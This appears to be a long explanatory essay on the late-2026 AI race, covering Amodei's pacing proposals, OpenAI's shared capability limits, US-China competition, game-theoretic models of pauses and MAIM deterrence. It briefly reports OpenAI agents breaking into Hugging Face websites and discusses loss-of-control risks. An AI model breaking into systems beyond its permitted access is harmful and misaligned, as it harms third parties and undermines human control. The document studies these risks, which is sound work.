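On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for a deliberate slowdown. He writes that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could do enormous damage within six to twelve months.

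Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. This doesn't require anyone to halt training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction may develop AI above a specified level of capability. A company could meet Amodei's definition by doing more safety work in parallel, without delaying any advance in capability.

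His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Banking regulators already place supervisors inside some banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that parts of this are "legally challenging" and need government support.
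- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest using inside evaluators to make pacing easier to sustain. This would work only if the evaluators could share what they learned, but companies have good reason to keep their methods secret.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed with Amodei within twenty-four hours. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk didn't mention any policy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later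 that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

At a staff meeting shortly before the essay came out, Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that by October he was taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it very hard to get every developer to agree.

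Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), moves from agreements to legislation. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the waiting period, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

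Anthropic adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days and has an exception for safety research. Amodei thinks every company should wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between that and what Anthropic will do alone gives a rough idea of how strong race pressure is. It is only a rough idea because Anthropic calls its version an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it.

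In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost too small to discuss. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Under Anthropic's own rule, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in his first essay to make AI safe. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which might provide roughly the time he wanted. These figures are upper limits, because engineers can keep working with older models during each wait.

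The six-week delay to pretraining is a larger sacrifice. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

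### OpenAI's shared limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another way for developers to slow down together. They would agree on levels of capability that none of them would pass until they could understand and monitor AI better. He did not set a first limit or a date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of prediction error that OpenAI already tracks internally. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Between 0.70 and 0.68, Pachocki expects further large changes in what AI can do. OpenAI's best unreleased model is already close to that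 range, at about 0.73.

Companies can't yet compare their perplexity scores, partly because they use different test data. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, also objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their average error per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total error of 1,200. The one that splits the page into 1,500 tokens scores 0.80, while the one that splits it into 1,750 scores 0.69 and appears to have reached the dangerous range.

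Measuring the error per character of the same text would solve that problem. A harder problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without changing its perplexity, so developers could stay within the limit and keep racing.

In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI backed shared standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. It wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. One would expect this complaint from a developer in a stag hunt, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because it makes further restraint depend on others.

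By early December each company had taken some steps on its own, but no binding joint limit existed. METR had begun assessing Anthropic from the inside. OpenAI had promised similar access and published its perplexity scores, which Pachocki admitted would help competitors. OpenAI's 30 November statement did not include a waiting period like Anthropic's, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had accepted Pachocki's limits.

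### The race to the top

Anthropic has always had to explain why a company so worried about AI builds it. Amodei answers that a careful company can start a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. The best researchers prefer to work for it, so other companies must match its practices to hire them. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

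Some of the evidence supports him. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Altman's promise to admit evaluators came within hours of Anthropic's. Both examples fit the copying seen in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

But companies can also copy each other when they weaken their safety commitments. OpenAI added a competitor clause six months after Anthropic did, although nobody has shown that one led to the other. A race to the top also works best for practices that recruits, customers or journalists notice, and these are not always the ones that prevent a catastrophe.

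Critics object that taking part also speeds up the race. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's progress pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would need. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, and Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic then needs to be in front.

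Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI set off the commercial race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's supporters can argue that restraint by one company achieved little, while its critics can argue that the arrival of a strong new competitor gave OpenAI and Google another reason to hurry.

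The argument depends on how much better practices cut the risk of disaster and how much lost time raises it, and nobody has measured either. If better practices cut the risk by a fifth but lost time raises it by a quarter, the two effects cancel, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A full answer also depends on what Anthropic's researchers would have done otherwise. Many might have gone to a competitor and sped up the race from there.

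### Why the companies held back

The simplest explanation for the summer pauses is fear of another incident, since they came soon after failures and mostly affected the kinds of training or testing that had gone wrong. Fear explains Anthropic's delay to pretraining less well, because Amodei says that no incident or suspicion of one prompted it.

Lawyers would have recommended some of the same steps. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers may be sued, and by late September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Legal risk is greatest where a model reaches outsiders, so a company worried mainly about lawsuits would delay releases and outside tests while training stronger models in private. Anthropic's delays to pretraining and internal use went further than that,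 as did OpenAI's September pause.

A shortage of computing power may also have made it easier for OpenAI to pause training. Siddiqui reports that in September demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training frees computers to serve paying customers. If the shortage was an important motive, OpenAI's training pauses should become rarer as it gains capacity.

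Sceptics have pointed to a possible financial motive since June, when Anthropic first suggested a temporary slowdown. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus calls that suggestion "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of a share offering. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of warning about disaster and then racing ahead. Investors might be impressed by a warning that AI is extremely powerful and reassured by a company's reputation for care.

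The share-offering explanation does not fit the timing well. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after Amodei's September essay and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own offering. Anthropic sold its shares in November and announced its biggest sacrifices afterwards, when it no longer had an offering to promote. Its share price rose about 8 per cent early on 30 November, the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times. This was only one morning's trading, but investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the delay.

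The most serious suspicion is that a joint slowdown would be a cartel. Suppose two companies each spend 10 for an even chance at a prize of 30, so each expects to gain 5. If both cut their spending to 5, their chances stay the same and each expects to gain 10, so they would want that agreement even if AI were harmless.

American courts and regulators are suspicious of agreements of this kind. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from joint testing and sharing safety information, and warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might prevent a coordinated pause too. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition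 itself could be the danger. There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the big car makers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement, so the law is more of an obstacle to coordination than to the steps companies have taken so far.

Regulation could protect the leading companies in a similar way. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, meaning rules that shield established firms from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the same charge in Freedom Bunker, arguing that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require. But Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying regulations should not protect a company from being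 sued. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Costly tests could still burden smaller rivals, whatever Amodei intends.

Outside inspection can't distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel, because a cartel also needs to catch members who cheat. The terms of the agreement would reveal more. A genuine safety agreement would lift its limits once developers met a stated safety goal, and a public authority would control the terms. The companies would spend the money they saved on safety work and continue to compete on the price of existing models. A cartel would prefer limits with no clear end and rules that restricted newcomers most.

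Anthropic's own restraint will be tested sooner. It stopped releasing new frontier models in the same month that Fable 5.2 put it at the top of a leading ranking, when it had the least to lose by waiting. Its February policy commits it to a delay only while it leads. If Anthropic loses its lead and still extends the pretraining delay beyond January because its safety work is unfinished, that will suggest race pressure is weaker than the policy implies.

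## Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

American technology companies and politicians often give China as the reason not to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An American pause might only change who gets to AGI first if China is racing, but if China isn't, American haste could give it a reason to start.

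People who say there is a race may mean that officials talk about one, that both governments are trying to reach AGI first, or that a government would be wise to try. Only the first claim has strong evidence, most of it from the American side.

### How officials describe the competition

The Trump administration calls AI competition with China a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title and describes victory as imperative. The plan's goal is for the United States to have the world's largest AI "ecosystem", which it says would let the country set technical standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is closer to leading a market than to making one invention first. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

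Trump refused to slow down after Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. On 26 September, a day after hosting China's president, Xi Jinping, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so when he calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he isn't claiming that anyone has built a system far beyond human ability.

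Chinese documents put more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Two months later, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan used competitive language about applications rather than AGI, and called for the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. In April 2023, however, the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of AGI.

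In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Such speeches are weak evidence of what either government intends, because a country that is behind has good reason to ask others to share, and a country that is ahead has good reason to oppose limits.

### How far behind China is

When Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, it scored 19 points higher than the best openly downloadable model, which came from the Chinese company Moonshot. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

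The lag in chips appears to be longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" and that the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier model. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was building its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has an interest in saying that American restrictions work. But if Chinese orders really are low, they would be surprising from a government determined to reach AGI within a year or two, which would presumably want every good chip it could get. They make more sense for a country preparing for a long competition in which it doesn't depend on its rival.

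Catching up is easier than leading, because a company can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and a state can try to steal the stronger model. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He says this makes cooperation harder.

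### Whether either government is racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, counts a country as racing to AGI only if the main purpose of its AI policy is to get there before anyone else. In July 2025, they thought no country met this definition, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models, which nobody would do in an all-out race.

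*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes the most detailed case against the claim that China is racing to AGI. He found no sign of a national effort to reach AGI first in Chinese leaders' public statements or in the available evidence on investment. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them probably believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat. American AI companies have used the story to argue against regulation. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States' chances against China.

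People who think China is racing to AGI can point to its companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. DeepSeek, another leading developer, has said from the start that its goal is AGI. The Chinese government has great influence over such companies and could quickly turn their work into a national project. It might also keep such a project secret, in which case the lack of public evidence would be only weak evidence that no project exists.

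The possibility that China is racing in secret is a weak argument by itself, because it would fit any amount of Chinese effort, including none. A secret project would still need chips, electricity and researchers, and the low orders for H200s don't suggest an all-out effort. A stronger argument is that if Alibaba or DeepSeek reached AGI, it would matter little to other countries whether the Chinese government had planned it.

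The United States government has no publicly known project to build AGI, and it has allowed exports of some advanced chips to China. A government determined to win a race would probably have blocked them. But several American companies are trying to build AGI, and the president is helping them race by opposing any measure to slow them.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department also tightened American policy by limiting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. So the two governments are clearly competing over AI, and their companies over AGI, but there is still little evidence that either government has organised its policy around reaching AGI first. Overestimating a rival can contribute to an arms buildup, as American fears of a missile gap with the Soviet Union did in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

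### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China was still a serious competitor. If an authoritarian state won, it might entrench its rule permanently. He therefore thought "the free world's very survival" depended on American victory.

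He also addressed safety concerns, arguing that a country with a long lead can "cash in" part of it by spending some months making its systems safe without falling behind. It could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the first part of this argument, since a leader in the model can take more precautions when its lead is longer.

Supporters see two further reasons to race. If AGI would cure diseases and raise living standards, delaying it would mean more deaths. And if researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by studying it, slowing its development also slows safety research.

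Later versions of the argument rely less on superintelligence, and some do not require AGI to arrive soon. Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, argued in 2025 that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

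The United States would find it hard to use its lead over China for safety work because individual companies make the decisions. American models may be seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are often only weeks apart. A company that spent three months on safety would still be ahead of China but would fall behind its American rivals. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to make all the companies slow down together, which is roughly what Amodei has proposed and Trump has rejected.

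### Why racing might not serve either side

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the case for racing by considering only a country's self-interest. They accept at first that AGI could come soon and give its owner a decisive advantage, then change the payoffs of a two-player game in three steps. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and the game is the same for its rival.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
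|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing adds catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows are prisoner's dilemmas, but the payoff for a mutual race is lower in the second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it because an AI escaping control is only one of the dangers. Someone could also misuse a system that works as intended, or a frightened rival could attack. Technical safety research can't fix these problems, and the political work that might, such as passing laws and negotiating treaties, is hard to speed up.

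Racing would also weaken the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. Much of that research consists of testing whether a system has become dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't stop without losing the race. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have only half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

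The third row reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain. A country with far better AI than its rivals might dominate them, but a country one step ahead might not, and a long lead is hard to keep. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security against theft, where level five means protection from the most capable states. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon adds that even a large lead in AGI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. A country could hide or move its weapons and build decoys, and an attacker could never fully test its plan in advance. If deterrence holds, the winner still couldn't safely invade the loser.

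Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this step, but this changes little. A country gets a payoff of 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races. Racing never leaves it worse off, so even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back makes racing the better choice.

Restraint is attractive only in the last row, which is a stag hunt. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects a payoff of 5*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above one third. If cooperation were worth 4 instead of 5, *p* would have to be above one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs should be taken seriously, but the amount of trust needed in a stag hunt depends on the exact numbers.

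The paper could have made a stronger case from its own premises. If winning brings less dominance, losing should also hurt less, but the paper keeps the payoff for being left behind at 0 throughout. It also sets aside the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between both countries had a lower payoff than being left behind, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival it knew was racing.

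### When self-interest leads to a moratorium

The paper by Roussel and colleagues from May 2026 puts such judgements into a formal model. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its safety level *s* is 1. A state that races has *s* = 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and four variables determine the rest:

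- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard. It is 0 if they are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is what each state loses in a catastrophe. It can be greater than 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck affects who wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability. With σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent if the two states start level.

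Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause as well when *C* is at least

*W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

If its rival races, the state does best to pause when *C* is at least

*sW*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

For two states that are level, *q* is one half, and the formulas give these ranges for *C*.

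| | Both race | Depends on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

In the first row, a joint pause can last only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. For each state to pause even against a racing rival, a catastrophe must be nearly nine times as bad. A smaller prize and a less predictable contest both make pausing easier. The middle column is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races.

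A fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. With Δ = 0.2, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard will also pause only if *C* is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other, whereas evenly matched states would need a *C* of 8.9 to do the same. The model thus gives some support to the case for a long American lead, provided that China also fears losing control.

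It is easy to show that self-interest can favour a moratorium if *C* has no upper limit, but harder to establish what value leaders actually give it. An official who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0 when *W* is 1, and will race. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of the technology is growing, citing American opinion polls, warnings from researchers, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the American polls don't measure fear in China, which matters just as much in the model.

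The word "moratorium" is also misleading. When both states pause in the model, one still builds superintelligence safely and gets the full prize. A real ban would leave both without superintelligence, and a state might value that outcome more or less than an even chance of winning. Similarly, σ is supposed to represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but it measures luck, because somebody always wins in the formulas.

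When the risk of racing rises from 15 to 30 per cent, level states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 can pause jointly at a *C* of only 0.6, but a state needs a *C* above 21 to pause while its rival races. The model assumes that a more dangerous shortcut is also faster, so a state that refuses it falls further behind. If recklessness added danger without adding much speed, both thresholds would fall.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, can't choose a middle course, and agree about the danger. They also treat each country as a single actor, although an American president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest.

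### How a race could start a war

In October 2026 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum returned to the subject with the political scientist Matthew Rendall in the "triple risk" paper. They warn that in a race the United States could lose, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the technology.

War could start in several ways. Military AI would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear state might hand some of those decisions to machines. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system designed to order a nuclear launch if an attack had killed the leadership. Each side would also find it hard to judge the other's strength, so both might expect to win a war. A state that believed its rival was about to gain permanent dominance might attack first. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China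 claims it as its own territory.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt that leaders would start a war over superintelligence. They may dismiss it as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres over a computer program. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence are also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Evidence that changed their minds could therefore reduce the risk of losing control while increasing the risk of war.

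Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas some methods of controlling AI also make it more useful, and a government might hesitate to share those.

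### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Fear of attack could also hold both sides back. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

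Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence would disable the project. It would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. If each state knows that the other would do this, neither gains by starting such a project. The threat is believable because a state that fears permanent subjugation, or an AI nobody controls, has a strong reason to carry it out.

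Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can see a missile launch or a mushroom cloud. Progress towards superintelligence is much harder to see. Suppose one large AI project in ten is close to a dangerous threshold, and a spy agency flags 80 per cent of those projects but also 10 per cent of the others. Out of 100 projects, it would raise eight correct alarms and nine false ones. A state that acted on every alarm would attack harmless projects more often than dangerous ones, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

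One reply is that a state can watch its rival's hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, when discussing treaties, that training the most advanced models may continue to require large clusters of computers, which are relatively easy to monitor. Poor security helps too, since a spy who can steal a company's model can also find out how good it is. A state only needs to know that its rival has a large project heading toward AGI, not exactly when it will succeed.

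Threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres works for a while at best. As algorithms improve, a developer will need fewer chips to reach the same level, and eventually a large data centre may not be necessary. Companies also have strong reasons to improve their security against theft, which would keep out saboteurs too. If cyberattacks stopped working, missile strikes would be the only option left, and a threat to bomb another nuclear power's territory is both less believable and more dangerous than a threat of cyberattack.

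In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller considers how a state might protect its AGI project from attack. It could harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals. Hardening and hiding would undermine MAIM. Reassurance, for example through openness about the project, would give rivals less reason to attack. Retaliation is difficult after covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it.

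Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain undecided about MAIM. It could buy time for safety research and agreements, but it would work only if both sides already believed in it. Neither government has publicly said it would attack a rival's AI project, so the threat may not deter anyone.

### What the US–China talks have produced

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

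ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China to "AI". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, but according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

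Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up a channel for incidents, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious ones, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. One likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover events that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

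In early November, Bessent said the countries also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

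Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would go further than a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". It is also unclear how either side could check that the other was keeping such a promise.

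None of these agreements limits how fast anyone develops AI, and Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". McGuire thought September's results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. The channel could still affect the race indirectly. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Roussel and colleagues, restraint depends on how dangerous each side believes the technology is. The other country's reports of real incidents might change that belief more than warnings from AI companies, which leaders can dismiss as self-interested.

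Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They still disagreed over AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

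## How competition could wear away human values

Even if a treaty ended the race to AGI, firms would still compete for customers, parties for votes and armies for military advantage, and all of them would use AI to compete. People who worry about value erosion have this everyday competition in mind.

### Three ways to lose a value

If every shop in a town closes on Sundays, one shop can take customers from the rest by opening. The others then open too, and each shop ends up with roughly its old share of customers, but no shopkeeper has a free Sunday. They all gave up something they valued to keep up, much as air forces gave up the limit on bombing cities in the Second World War. Dafoe suggested in 2020 that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies.

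In the widely read blog essay *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) uses the term "multipolar trap" for situations in which competition wears away values. One competitor finds that giving up a value helps them compete. Those who do the same prosper and the others drop out, until the remaining competitors are back in their old relative positions but without the value. The process can then repeat with other values.

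A value can also disappear without anyone giving it up. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Some spend part of their time on music, jokes and friendship, while others spend all of it working to pay for more copies. The second group multiplies faster and comes to make up nearly the whole population. In a bleaker version, minds replace parts of themselves with standard software that does the same job better, until the economy is richer than ever but no conscious beings are left to enjoy the wealth.

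In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe said that a group with an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, which either adopt what works or lose their resources to the fitter group.

Finally, people might hand decisions to AI because firms that keep slower human managers lose customers. After enough of these changes, people may have little left to decide, even if nobody wanted them to matter less.

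Alexander gives four reasons why so much of value has survived competition. People often have spare resources, so they can tolerate some inefficiency. Physical limits rule out some cruelties, since even a slave owner has to feed his slaves. Firms and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they want. And people can coordinate, for example by passing laws. He fears that technology will weaken these protections.

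*Moloch*, a short reply to Alexander, points out that optimisation doesn't have to destroy everything people value, and gives democratic elections as an example. Candidates may work hard at looking good on television, but they also lose votes if the hospitals stop working.

### Does someone else have to pay?

One reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay objected that competition wears away values only where it harms outsiders. Many customers will pay more for a safer car or baby product, so manufacturers compete to provide one. When manufacturers leave out a safety feature, it may be because customers don't want it. Ford once offered seat belts as a $27 option, and only 2 per cent of its buyers took them. The reader blamed the loss of privacy on governments, which face little direct competition, and on consumers who chose cheaper or better services over privacy. The reader agreed that competition would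 make AI less safe, but only because an unsafe AI would harm third parties. If AGI threatened only its developers and their customers, the reader argued, safety would not be a big problem.

Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than of the customer. Competition will encourage whatever safety helps a developer win, but the rest is at risk. He also argued that competitors can lose things they value even when the risk is only to themselves. As pressure rises, some competitors drop out, and the others put more into winning and less into everything else.

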